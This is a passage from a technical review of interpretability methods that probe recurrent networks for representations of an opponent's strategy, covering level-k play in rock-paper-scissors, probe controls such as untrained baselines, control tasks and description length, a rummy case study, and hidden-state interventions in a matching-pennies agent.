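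Stepanik notes that a real participant might have reacted to a real change, but argues that this would only have made the change easier to detect. However, joining the two halves could have made detection harder, because a level-1 or level-2 bot in the second half was responding to throws from earlier in its own block, which Stepanik had cut. In the first rounds after the join, the bot's throws might therefore not have fit any level, given the moves the LSTM had received. The quick recovery suggests either that the bots had short memories or that the classifiers could tolerate a few misleading rounds.

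The splice is good evidence that the encoding follows the bot's current level instead of staying at the first one, but it doesn't show whether the LSTM uses the encoding. The splice alters the hidden state only by changing the input moves, so any network that keeps track of recent moves would give a similar result, even one that stores the bot's level but doesn't use it when predicting. To test whether the LSTM uses the encoding, an experiment would have to alter the hidden state directly while keeping the moves the same.

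This test is also why Stepanik thinks the LSTM's updating is probably not Bayesian. A Bayesian observer who assumes a fixed level would keep favoring the old level long after the opponent switched, which the LSTM clearly does not do. In the simplified game, each fitting throw changes the odds between levels 0 and 2 by a factor of 18, so after 18 rounds at level 2 and 17 at level 0, such an observer would still give level 0 a probability of only about 5 percent.

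However, an observer who applies Bayes' rule to only the last eight rounds recovers quickly. Four rounds after the change, the window holds four throws for each level and the odds are even. After the fifth, they are 324 to 1 in favour of the new level:

$$\frac{P(\text{new level})}{P(\text{old level})} = 18^{\,n-(8-n)} = 18^{\,2n-8}$$

Here n is the number of rounds since the change, up to eight. Once the earlier stretch fills the window, its length makes no difference. A quick recovery is therefore evidence only against an observer who remembers every round and assumes a fixed level.

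Stepanik's training examples are also eight rounds long. It isn't entirely clear how the LSTM received the longer series, but the paper defines the input at each time step as a whole window of eight rounds. If the LSTM started afresh on such a window at every step, then eight rounds after the change its input would have contained no rounds played at the old level. Lasting lock-in would have been impossible however the LSTM weighted the evidence, so the test could have had only one outcome.

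The classifiers for the first few steps suggest instead that the LSTM ran through the series without a break, since at step 0 there were not yet eight rounds to read. In that case, the quick recovery shows that older rounds had less influence on the hidden state. The LSTM's training would explain this. It never had to predict a throw from more than eight rounds, so retaining evidence for longer never improved its predictions. It also had to follow changes in the players' recent habits, for which old throws are a poor guide.

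A forget gate below 1 is enough to produce such a recovery. Suppose one entry of the cell state gains 0.5 for every throw that fits level 2 and loses 0.5 for every throw that fits level 0, while the forget gate keeps 80 percent of the old value each round. During a long stretch at level 2, the entry rises to about 2.5 and stays there. After a change to level 0, it goes to 1.5, 0.7, 0.06 and −0.45, so its sign changes on the fourth throw. If the forget gate stayed at 1, the entry would reach 9 after 18 rounds at level 2 and would take another 18 at level 0 to return to zero. Nobody has shown that Stepanik's LSTM keeps a count like this, but the example shows how an ordinary LSTM can avoid lock-in without a special mechanism for detecting changes.

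Forgetting is the simpler explanation for this LSTM's quick recovery. A network that allowed for a possible change of level would also recover quickly. But this LSTM had little opportunity to learn that levels can change, because the bot kept to one level throughout every block, whereas Genewein and colleagues trained their networks on data with many changes.

### Levels or unordered strategies

One of Stepanik's two reservations about the comparison with level-k theory is that the LSTM may have learned to recognise several distinct strategies without representing them as levels. Levels in the theory are ordered, with level 2 further from level 0 than level 1 is, but accurate classification doesn't require this order.

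A network could predict the bots very well, and let a classifier name their level almost every time, without representing anything about one player reasoning about another. It would only need to learn three patterns. If the level-0 bot mostly repeats its favourite throw, the network can recognise it by the repetition. It can recognise the level-1 bot as one that beats whatever the participant has been throwing. A level-2 bot that goes only by its own last throw repeats the cycle scissors, paper, rock whatever the participant does, and the network can learn that cycle.

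Stepanik thinks such a simple task probably can't settle the matter, because with only three moves the higher levels mostly look like lower ones. This is too pessimistic about the game, since enough rounds with different favourites can separate levels 0 to 5. The narrower problem is that the bot used only three levels. Three levels are in order whenever level 1 lies between the other two, and a random arrangement along a line would put it there a third of the time. A network might also well place levels 0 and 2 close together, because both depend on the bot's own past throws, while level 1 depends on the participant's.

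For tasks with more distinguishable levels, Stepanik proposes shuffling the level labels in the classifier's training data to see whether accuracy drops. It would not drop with the kind of classifier used here, because each label has its own output, so swapping the labels for levels 1 and 2 throughout the data only swaps two outputs. Shuffling could reveal an order only if the probe had to place the levels on a single scale, for example by predicting the level as a number from a weighted sum.

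*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes suitable tasks, games in which language models choose numbers against opponents at levels as high as 9. In one condition the model receives no description of the opponent and can only look up its past choices, which is close to the problem Stepanik's LSTM faced. With ten levels instead of three, it would be much easier to tell whether an ordered representation arose by chance.

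Stepanik's other reservation is that the updating may not be Bayesian. Stepanik considers the defence that a system can follow a rule closely without performing the calculation, as an expert pool player's shots obey the laws of mechanics even if the player has never studied them. But because of the spliced blocks, Stepanik prefers to call the LSTM an "educated guesser" that settles confidently on levels that fit the latest throw and changes its estimate when later throws contradict it.

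An ideal observer does much the same. If the level-0 bot throws a certain move 20 percent of the time and the level-2 bot throws it 90 percent of the time, seeing that move multiplies the odds of level 2 over level 0 by 4.5. An early preference for level 2 can therefore be reasonable even if it later proves wrong. The guesser would depart from Bayes' rule if its confidence were out of proportion to the evidence, for example if it gave level 2 a probability of 95 percent in cases where level 2 was right only 80 percent of the time. Stepanik reports no comparison of confidence with accuracy, and one based on the classifiers' output would test the classifiers more than the LSTM.

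### Test data and missing comparisons

Stepanik chose the number of hidden units, the window length, the batch size and the learning rate to minimise the error on the test set. The reported accuracy is somewhat inflated because these settings suit the games used to measure it. This could hardly explain the difference between 92 percent and 33 percent, but it casts more doubt on the finding that eight rounds was the best window length. A longer window also leaves fewer training examples, with 18 per series for a window of 18 rounds compared with 28 for a window of eight. Eight may have done best for that reason, even if older rounds contained useful information.

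It's also unclear whether the same people contributed to both the training and the test data. The 120 test blocks are a fifth of the 600 that a hundred participants would have played, with exactly 40 at each level. A purely random draw of 120 blocks would give these numbers less than 1 percent of the time. Holding out all the blocks from 20 participants would always give them, but so would a random draw balanced by level, so a separation by participant is plausible but not certain.

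Having the same participants in the training and test data would probably inflate the accuracy on the bot very little, because the bot followed the same rules against everyone. It could inflate the 59 percent accuracy on participants' throws more, because the network might learn individual habits. It would be worse if Stepanik had split the LSTM's examples by window instead of by block, because neighbouring windows share seven of their eight rounds. Stepanik describes the classifiers' test data in terms of blocks but does not say how the LSTM's examples were split.

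The most serious gap is that Stepanik did not run the same classifiers on an untrained LSTM or on the raw moves. Without those baselines, it is hard to tell how much of the 99 percent accuracy comes from what the LSTM learned and how much from the classifiers' own hidden layers. The baselines might or might not come close to that accuracy. In a study of language models, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a predictor trained on the observable features of the game nearly matched the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, but did no better than chance at predicting the opponent's type.

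Stepanik released the code with the paper, but readers have to request the data. Buergi and colleagues have since published behavioural data from the same kind of task. A researcher could use them to run a cleaner version of the experiment by keeping whole participants out of the training data, choosing the settings on a separate set of games and adding the missing baselines. This would not be an exact replication, because the scanned groups of 50 and 47 people don't match Stepanik's hundred, and people in the second group played nine blocks each instead of six.

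Other recent work on rock-paper-scissors has looked for readable models of the players instead of examining a network's hidden state. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used 300-round games between 411 people and 15 kinds of bot, and had language models play the same bots. They then searched for simple programs that predicted each player's moves, using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite short programs and keeps those that score well. The best simple programs for people and for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro both contained an explicit model of the opponent, and Gemini's was more elaborate.

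Wang and colleagues also trained a GRU on the players' moves, but only as a benchmark for the programs' accuracy, because they considered it too hard to interpret. They caution that even a readable program that predicts well may not match the process that produced the moves. Their games would suit an experiment like Stepanik's. The rule behind every bot is known, so a probe could try to identify the bot from the GRU's hidden state, and 300 rounds against one opponent would allow training windows much longer than eight rounds.

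## Controls that give a probe's accuracy meaning

A flexible probe can work out an opponent's level from just a record of recent throws, so researchers compare its accuracy with that of similar probes in cases where the network can't have learned anything about levels.

### How a probe can succeed on its own

Suppose that Ana throws at random and that Ben is a bot playing at level 0, 1 or 2 without slips. Each player's favourite is again that player's last throw. If Ana last threw rock and Ben last threw paper, Ben will throw paper at level 0 or 1 and rock at level 2. Ben then throws rock, so he is at level 2. A probe needs only these three throws and a table of 27 entries, one for each combination, to reach this answer.

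One throw settles the matter only when the favourites coincide, which happens in a third of rounds. In another third, levels 1 and 2 make the same throw, and in the rest levels 0 and 1 do. After n throws, doubt remains only if every round was of the same ambiguous kind, and the best guess then fails one time in three. The probe's accuracy is therefore

$$1 - \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3^{n}}$$

Accuracy is 78 percent after one throw and 99.97 percent after seven, the most throws a window of eight rounds allows. A flexible probe could reach that accuracy from the moves alone.

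A linear probe on the same list of moves would do no better than guessing. Any single round is equally likely at every level, and the level shows only in how each throw relates to the round before, which a weighted sum of separate rounds can't capture. But even an untrained recurrent network combines information across rounds. At each step it applies a curved function such as tanh to a random weighted sum of the old state and the new round, so its state depends on combinations of rounds, some of which may correlate with the level.

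Engineers have long used the record of past inputs in an untrained recurrent network's hidden state. In reservoir computing, they leave the network at its random starting weights and train only a readout. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured how good this record is by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from an LSTM's hidden state. The probes did better on untrained LSTMs than on any of the trained ones, apparently because training had made the networks discard some of the detail.

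### Majority class and raw moves

The simplest control is a predictor that always predicts the most common class. With three equally common levels it scores 33 percent, but if 70 percent of the blocks had a level-0 bot, it would score 70 percent without using the hidden state. Some researchers remove this problem by averaging the accuracy over classes, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does for a language model whose responses fell into groups of 42 and 58. Both methods rule out only class frequencies as the explanation for a probe's score.

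A stricter control trains a probe on the moves instead of the hidden state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires such a control, counting a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only if it beats both a baseline that always guesses the majority class and a classifier that sees just the text of the question. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls for comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface features.

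For Ben's level, whether a probe on the hidden state beats a classifier on the moves depends on which classifier is used. A linear probe on the moves scores 33 percent, so a linear probe on the hidden state could beat it easily. That would show that the computation between the input and the hidden state made Ben's level easier for a linear probe to read. The strongest classifier on the moves scores 99.97 percent, and no probe on a state computed from those moves can do better, so failing to beat it doesn't count against the network. Neither comparison shows whether training made the level easier to read.

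### The same network before training

As a control, researchers run the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Zhang and Bowman did this for labelling words by part of speech and by a finer grammatical category. With all the labelled data, probes on the best of the trained networks scored 97 and 93 percent, and probes on untrained LSTMs scored about 94 and 85. With 1 percent of the labels, the trained network's scores fell only to 95 and 84 percent, while the untrained scores fell to about 75 and 62. The untrained state still held much of the relevant information, but a probe needed many more examples to extract it.

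*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) shows how much can depend on probing an untrained copy of the network. The study probed a network that designs molecules step by step. Linear probes recovered chemical properties well and fell to chance on shuffled labels, so they weren't memorising. But probes on an untrained copy reached an R² of 0.581 for how drug-like a molecule is, against 0.586 for the trained network, and were within 0.036 of the trained network's R² on every other property. The probes had mostly measured information that the architecture and input format provide without training. Training did have an effect, since only the trained network designs good molecules, but these probes couldn't detect it.

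That study used only one untrained network, and results can vary with the random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a statistical test that compares the trained network with many random ones. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social photographs in a dead fish. In the paper's example, a probe on a randomly initialised language model predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Twenty random networks are enough for a basic test, because if the probe is more accurate on the trained network than on all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

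The paper calls this a low bar, and a network can meet it without using the variable. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of some property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained network. The equivalent for rock-paper-scissors would be to train an LSTM only on games against level-1 bots and then probe it on games against bots of all three levels. If the probe could still identify the level, its success on the original LSTM would not show that training on several levels had taught the network to distinguish them.

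### Random labels and selectivity

The controls so far change what the probe receives. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) change what it has to predict. For part-of-speech labelling, their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. Since no rule connects the words to their labels, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

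$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as grammatical ones.

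Two consecutive rounds of rock-paper-scissors can follow 81 patterns, and a control task could assign each pattern a random level. In a hypothetical example, a linear probe scores 95 percent on the real levels and 45 percent on the random ones, while a large nonlinear probe scores 99 and 93 percent. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 50 points for the linear probe and 6 for the large one. The large probe is more accurate, but its 99 percent is weak evidence of how the hidden state is organised, because the probe could have learned nearly any rule about the last two rounds.

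Low selectivity can come from the representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74 percent on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task, although other tests in the same study indicated that the method was unusually selective. A control task's random labels depend on which word is present, so they are easier to learn from a representation that preserves the word. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were almost equally accurate on an untrained LSTM (96.3 percent) and on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent), but the probes' selectivities were 20.6 and 31.4 respectively. They concluded that probes on the untrained network relied more on the word's identity. Likewise, a probe for reasoning level would be less selective on an LSTM that stored the last two rounds very clearly.

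Random labels can also test the experimental procedure, if the researcher shuffles the real labels among whole games. Nothing a probe learns from shuffled labels should carry over to new games, so even a huge probe should score at chance. A higher score would suggest a leak between training and test data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled sequences of labels this way, and its control probes stayed at the baseline while the real ones were nearly perfect on most tasks. *From Behavior to Mechanism* also used shuffling to account for its small sample. Its probe had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so it could fit the training data perfectly whether or not there was any signal. The researchers therefore repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to see what scores chance could produce.

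If the opponent always switches from level 0 to level 1 at round 18 in the blocks used to fit a probe, the probe could predict the level from the round number alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. A probe that beats this control must use information other than position.

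### Smaller probes and shorter descriptions

Another way to keep a probe from working out the answer itself is to make it small. Hewitt and Liang cut their probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help. A small probe can't do the most elaborate calculations, but the right size is unclear in advance. In the earlier example, a 27-entry table was enough to infer a level from three throws, and a small network can learn a table like that.

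Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid choosing a limit by measuring how hard the probe had to work. They imagine that one person has the hidden states and the labels, another has only the hidden states, and the first must send the labels in as few bits as possible. In their online version, the sender transmits the first few labels without any help. Both people then train the same probe on these, use it to compress the next batch, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and batches ending at t₁, t₂ and so on up to the last one, t_S, the total length is

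$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\bigl(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1},\dots,h_{t_{i+1}}\bigr)$$

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

Sending the labels for 120 blocks at three levels takes 190 bits without a probe. Suppose that after 12 labels, a probe on network A gives the correct level a probability of 0.9 from then on. The first 12 labels take 19 bits and the other 108 take 16, for a total of 35. A probe on network B does no better than chance until it has 60 labels and then does as well as the probe on A, for a total of 104 bits. Both probes end up with the same accuracy, but the level is much easier to extract from A.

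Description length distinguishes cases that accuracy can mix up. On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe scored 93.7 percent on parts of speech and 96.3 percent on random labels, so its selectivity was negative. Yet encoding the real labels took 173 kilobits, compared with 302 for the random ones. In a second experiment, probes on trained and untrained networks scored 97.8 and 95.7 percent, but the code was about 50 percent longer for the untrained network. The results also stayed stable when they changed the probe's size or random seed. Description length still measures only how readily a probe can learn the variable, so, like accuracy, it needs to be compared with the result from an untrained network.

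### Keeping games and participants apart

Splitting the data by whole games keeps near copies of the test rounds out of the training data. Splitting by participant also prevents the probe from relying on how a particular person tends to respond to each bot. With either split, the probe itself could still compute the level from the moves, because a rule that does this works just as well on new games and new people.

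Every baseline should use the same train-test split. A S and colleagues repeated their comparison with no core molecular structure shared between training and test sets. Scores on the trained network barely changed, but the baseline that used standard chemical descriptors fell from 0.612 to 0.568 on drug-likeness. That baseline had beaten the network by 0.026 on the random split but lost by 0.019 on the stricter one.

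### The dispute over probe complexity

Selectivity and size limits both assume that a probe should do as little as possible. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this. They take the purpose of probing to be measuring the mutual information between a variable T and a representation R, which is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. A probe q gives a lower bound:

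$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

H(T) is the uncertainty about the variable beforehand, and the last term is the average number of bits the probe needs per label. Three equally likely levels carry 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If a probe needs 0.6 bits per label, the hidden state holds at least 0.98 bits about the level. If another probe needs only 0.1, the hidden state holds at least 1.48. The higher bound is closer to the true value, however complicated the probe is. On this view, the representation encoding the variable and the probe merely learning the task are not competing explanations. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language.

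They also proved a consequence of their argument: if a network gives every sentence a different representation, the representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language and nothing about the network. They compared BERT, a transformer language model, with fixed word representations that ignore context, and BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages tested. They concluded that researchers should define and measure ease of extraction, which is close to what advocates of simple probes already wanted.

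*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) measures the information an observer can extract from a representation after seeing a limited number of labelled examples. By this measure, processing can add information by making a pattern easier to learn. With very little data, however, observers overfit to BERT's high-dimensional representations and predicted worse than they would have without them. With unlimited data and a flexible enough observer, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information, which processing cannot increase.

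Later work has mostly settled on reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reviews the argument that what an accuracy is evidence of depends on how complex the decoder is. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that a linear probe can succeed on a network that isn't organised mainly around the probed variable, and can fail on one that represents it linearly if many variables share the same directions.

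If a linear probe can recover an opponent's level from a trained network but not from an untrained one, training has made the level easier to read. The most powerful probe is better for showing that information is missing. An LSTM with limited numerical precision eventually loses information about old rounds, and if even a strong probe with plenty of data can't recover a bot's level from 20 rounds earlier, the network has probably lost it.

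### A worked case: the opponent's hand in rummy

Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, trained a network to play two-player Indian rummy. Each player holds 13 cards and tries to form runs and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the face-up discard, which the opponent sees, or a hidden card from the deck, and then discards one. Mohan recorded 256 numbers from the network's last shared layer in 6,000 games against three programmed opponents. A linear probe then predicted which of the 52 cards the opponent held. Mohan split the data by game and used 80 percent for training.

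The baseline was card counting, which rules out the cards known to be elsewhere and treats all the others as equally likely.

| Method | AUC | Share of the opponent's cards among the 13 top-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 24.9% |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% |

AUC is the probability that a card in the opponent's hand gets a higher score than a card outside it, with ties counting as half. The probe's gain in AUC is modest, at 0.034. Its gain in top-13 recall (the last column) is larger, from 4.8 correct cards to 6.1. AUC includes many pairs that card counting already ranks correctly because one of the two cards is visibly elsewhere, while top-13 recall depends only on the 13 highest-scoring cards.

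Mohan concludes that the network identifies the opponent's cards better than public information alone could. That can't be literally true, because the network receives only public information and its own hand. Its inputs include the cards the opponent has picked up from the discard pile. Anyone following the game knows that the opponent holds these cards until discarding them, but the card-counting baseline gives them no more weight than any other unseen cards.

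This omission could explain the whole gain in recall. Card counting's 37.3 percent corresponds to about 35 possible cards. If the opponent holds three known pickups, an observer who ranks those first and guesses the other ten from the remaining 32 would find about 6.1 cards (3 + 10 × 10/32), the same as the probe. The observer's AUC would be about 0.78, higher than the probe's. Mohan doesn't report how many pickups the opponents usually held, so the omission could explain less of the gain than this.

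Because the data were split by game, leakage between neighbouring turns is unlikely to explain the probe's accuracy, and the probe is linear, so it can't have done much inference itself. But the result doesn't show whether the network learned to infer hidden cards or just passes the list of pickups through to its last layer. Mohan didn't run a linear probe on the network's 527 inputs, which would test for simple copying, or on an untrained copy of the network, which would show how much training contributed.

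## A recurrent agent that identifies its opponent in matching pennies

In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, Ostrow, Yang and Seo (2022) trained an LSTM to play matching pennies and rewarded it for winning, whereas Stepanik's LSTM predicted throws in games that were already over. A probe could identify the type of opponent from the network's hidden state. Ostrow, Yang and Seo also changed the part of the hidden state that encoded the opponent's type in the middle of games, which Stepanik did not try, and the agent's rewards fell to chance.

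Ostrow and colleagues wanted an agent that could cope with unfamiliar opponents. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) read other agents' goals from the hidden layers of agents trained to cooperate, but agents trained by the standard method often failed with new partners. Those agents had no memory and always trained with the same partners. Ostrow and colleagues expected a recurrent network to generalise better if it trained against many different opponents.

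### The agent and its opponents

Before each choice, the agent receives four numbers that encode its own last choice and whether it won, from which the opponent's last choice follows. These go into an LSTM with 128 units. One output, the actor, gives the probability of each choice, and another, the critic, estimates the reward still to come. In this kind of training, known as advantage actor-critic, a choice becomes more likely if it turns out better than the critic expected:

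$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

r is the reward for the round, V is the critic's estimate and γ is a discount on later rewards. For example, the critic might predict 5 points before a round and another 4.7 after the agent wins 1. The advantage A is then about 0.7, so training makes the agent's choice more likely in similar states.

The agent trained against 310 opponents from three classes. The opponent changed every 150 rounds, and the agent never received a label for it. The researchers then tested the agent on five more classes, which brought the total to 503 strategies.

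| Class | How it plays | Best possible reward per round | In training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-based | Repeats a fixed sequence of 1 to 6 choices | 1 | Yes |
| Linear combination | Weighs recent choices and outcomes | Above 0.5 | Yes |
| MP 1 | Exploits regularities in the agent's choices | 0.5 | Yes |
| MP 1+2 | Exploits regularities in the agent's choices and outcomes | 0.5 | No |
| Mimicry | Copies the agent's choice from 1 to 5 rounds ago | 1 | No |
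| Anti-correlated bandit | Rewards one side with probability p and the other with 1 − p, redrawn every 50 to 75 rounds | p | No |
| Softmax Q-learner | Learns each side's value and favours the better one | Above 0.5 | No |
| ε-greedy Q-learner | Picks the side it values more, except with probability ε | 1 − ε | No |

A pattern-based opponent might repeat heads, heads, tails for the whole block, so an agent that spots the pattern can win every round. MP 1 is much harder to beat. *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games* (Harré, 2018) describes the algorithm, which researchers first used against monkeys. MP 1 estimates how often the player picks each side, both overall and after each recent run of one to four choices, and tests whether any of these frequencies differs significantly from half. If none does, it chooses at random. Otherwise, it plays against the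 strongest bias. If the agent shows heads 70 percent of the time after two tails, and the algorithm counters heads 70 percent of the time, the agent wins only 42 percent of those rounds.

MP 1+2 runs the same tests and also checks what the player does after recent combinations of choices and outcomes. *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* (Wang, Ortega and colleagues, 2022) used this version against mice. The added tests matter against a player who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. If the opponent chooses at random, such a player wins half the time and so stays and switches equally often. MP 1 tests only the choices, which look random, but MP 1+2 can detect the rule.

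The linear-combination opponents follow a formula with two to four rounds of memory:

$$\log\frac{P(c_{t+1}=1)}{1-P(c_{t+1}=1)} = b_0 + b_1 \cdot c + b_2 \cdot (r \odot c)$$

The lists c and r hold recent choices and outcomes, coded as 1 or −1, and the coefficients b differ between opponents. If the only nonzero coefficient is the one for the latest product of outcome and choice, and it equals 0.85, the opponent follows win-stay/lose-switch with 70 percent probability.

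In matching pennies, this rule amounts to level-1 play. When the agent is the matcher, an opponent that has just won showed a different coin from the agent's, and one that has just lost showed the same coin. Staying after a win and switching after a loss therefore both produce the opposite of the agent's last coin, which is the best response to an agent that repeats its last choice. If the opponent follows the rule 70 percent of the time, the agent's best reply is to switch every time, which wins 70 percent of rounds. If the opponent follows it only 30 percent of the time, the agent should always stay. The trained agent responded correctly across the range used in training, from 30 to 70 percent, and also did well at lower probabilities.

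The agent adjusted to a new opponent within about 20 rounds if the opponent was one that an agent can beat more than half the time. The weights don't change during a test, so this adjustment must happen in the network's internal state. Across the eight opponent classes, the agent's rewards did not differ significantly from those of agents trained on a single class, and they were higher than an untrained network's against every class.

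### One probe for every round

Ostrow and colleagues recorded the agent's hidden state over 22,500 rounds against opponents from the three training classes and fitted a linear probe, using logistic regression, to identify the opponent from it. The agent then played 450 rounds against other opponents before facing the training classes again. In these later games, the same probe identified the type of opponent with 95 percent accuracy after 20 rounds of a block and 100 percent after 50.

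Stepanik trained a new classifier for every time step, so each one could rely on a different feature of the hidden state. The probe here used the same weights for all rounds and still worked after a gap of 450 rounds. The network must therefore return to much the same region of its state space whenever it faces the same type of opponent, whatever happened in between. This also makes it more plausible that the network uses the information, because its own weights are the same in every round and can use a stable code more easily than a changing one. The gap also rules out the possibility that the probe succeeded only because its test states were near copies of its training states.

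Even a stable code could represent something other than the opponent's strategy. The agent's success differs between the three classes, and the critic has to estimate future reward from the hidden state, so a linear probe could very likely find some measure of recent success there. Suppose that an agent wins every round against pattern opponents, 70 percent against linear-combination opponents and half against MP 1. An observer who only counted wins would identify the class about 88 percent of the time after 20 such rounds and 95 percent after 50. The probe was more accurate than that, so it probably used other information too, but the win rate alone could account for much of its accuracy. Ostrow and colleagues report no comparison with a probe on the win rate or on the recent moves.

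They also report no probe on an untrained network, although they used an untrained network as a baseline for reward. A conference abstract on the same work partly fills this gap. Ostrow (2022), in *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics*, found that a robust representation of the opponent and adaptive play emerged together over training and were significantly correlated. This suggests that the untrained network did not already have such a representation. The correlation is weak evidence that the agent's play depends on the representation, because almost any two things that improve with training will correlate.

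### Resetting the opponent

The researchers therefore intervened on the hidden state during play. They took the directions that the probe used to tell opponents apart and turned them into a set of axes at right angles to each other, each of length one. These are the rows of a table W. For a hidden state s, the list Ws gives its position along the axes. To make the state look as it would against a different opponent, they chose new coordinates ĉ and applied

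$$s' = s + W^{\top}(\hat{c} - W s)$$

The term in brackets is how far the hidden state still has to move along each axis, and multiplying it by the transpose of W converts it into a change in the hidden units. The part of the hidden state perpendicular to the axes stays the same.

With three hidden units and a single axis (0.6, 0.8, 0), the state (1, 2, 3) has the coordinate 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. If the other opponent's coordinate is −0.8, the state has to move by −3 along the axis. That subtracts 1.8 from the first unit and 2.4 from the second, giving the new state (−0.8, −0.4, 3). A reset moves the coordinate to the value it has for a particular opponent, unlike steering or erasure.

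All the axes were also at right angles to the direction that the actor reads to make its choice. If the actor in the example reads the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0), its score is −0.4 both before and after the reset. The reset can therefore affect play only through the way the network computes its later states. This precaution is valuable because an agent plays differently against different opponents, so a probe could otherwise have identified the opponent partly from the choice the agent was about to make.

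After the reset, the agent's reward fell to chance and the probe's accuracy fell to zero. The fall in accuracy mainly confirms that the reset worked, since the researchers had moved the state to a place that the probe classifies as a different opponent. The fall in reward is the main finding, and Ostrow and colleagues conclude that the opponent representation contributes causally to performance. In the abstract, they call it "necessary for adaptive behavior".

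### A different opponent or a damaged network

If the agent used the representation as information about its opponent, the reset should have made it play as though it faced the implanted opponent. Mere disruption of the network should have worsened its play in some way unrelated to that opponent. A fall to chance is consistent with both explanations. Suppose the real opponent repeats a pattern and the researchers implant the coordinates for MP 1. An agent that used those coordinates to identify its opponent would start to randomise, which is the best reply to MP 1, and would win half the time. An agent whose damaged state produced random choices would also win half the time.

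Testing other pairs of opponents would distinguish the two explanations. If the real opponent follows win-stay/lose-switch 70 percent of the time, and the implanted state belongs to one that follows it 30 percent of the time, an agent that used the implanted identity would always stay and win only 30 percent of rounds, well below chance. An agent that the reset had left stuck on one side would also win 30 percent, so the experiment should include the opposite swap. There, an agent that used the implanted identity would always switch and again win 30 percent, but a stuck agent would win 70 percent. Ostrow and colleagues had already measured how often the agent stays against each of these opponents, so they could have checked whether its choices after the reset suited the implanted opponent. However, they report only reward and the probe's accuracy for the reset.

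Their swaps were also between classes, which makes such a prediction harder. Within a class of linear-combination opponents, staying works better against some and switching works better against others. Moving the state to the coordinates of one particular opponent would give a clearer test.

They report no control with a random subspace of the same size either. Such a control would show whether any change of that size ruins the agent's play, but it has to resemble the original intervention. Ten dimensions account for 95 percent of the variance in the network's states in games against training opponents. On average, only 8 percent of the squared length of a random direction among the 128 units lies within those ten. Moving the state far in that direction could do damage because the network has never been in such a state. A fairer control would use random directions within the ten dimensions,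 at right angles to the actor's direction as before. The researchers could also reset the state to the coordinates of the same opponent from another game. If that left the reward intact, the procedure itself would be a less likely cause of the fall.

The actual reset might also have produced unnatural states, since it combines one opponent's coordinates with the rest of a state that arose against another. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can happen even when both original states are natural. If natural states fill a circle of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside. They found unnatural states with three common intervention methods. Some of these states are harmless,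 but others activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, which can even produce the behaviour a researcher hoped to see.

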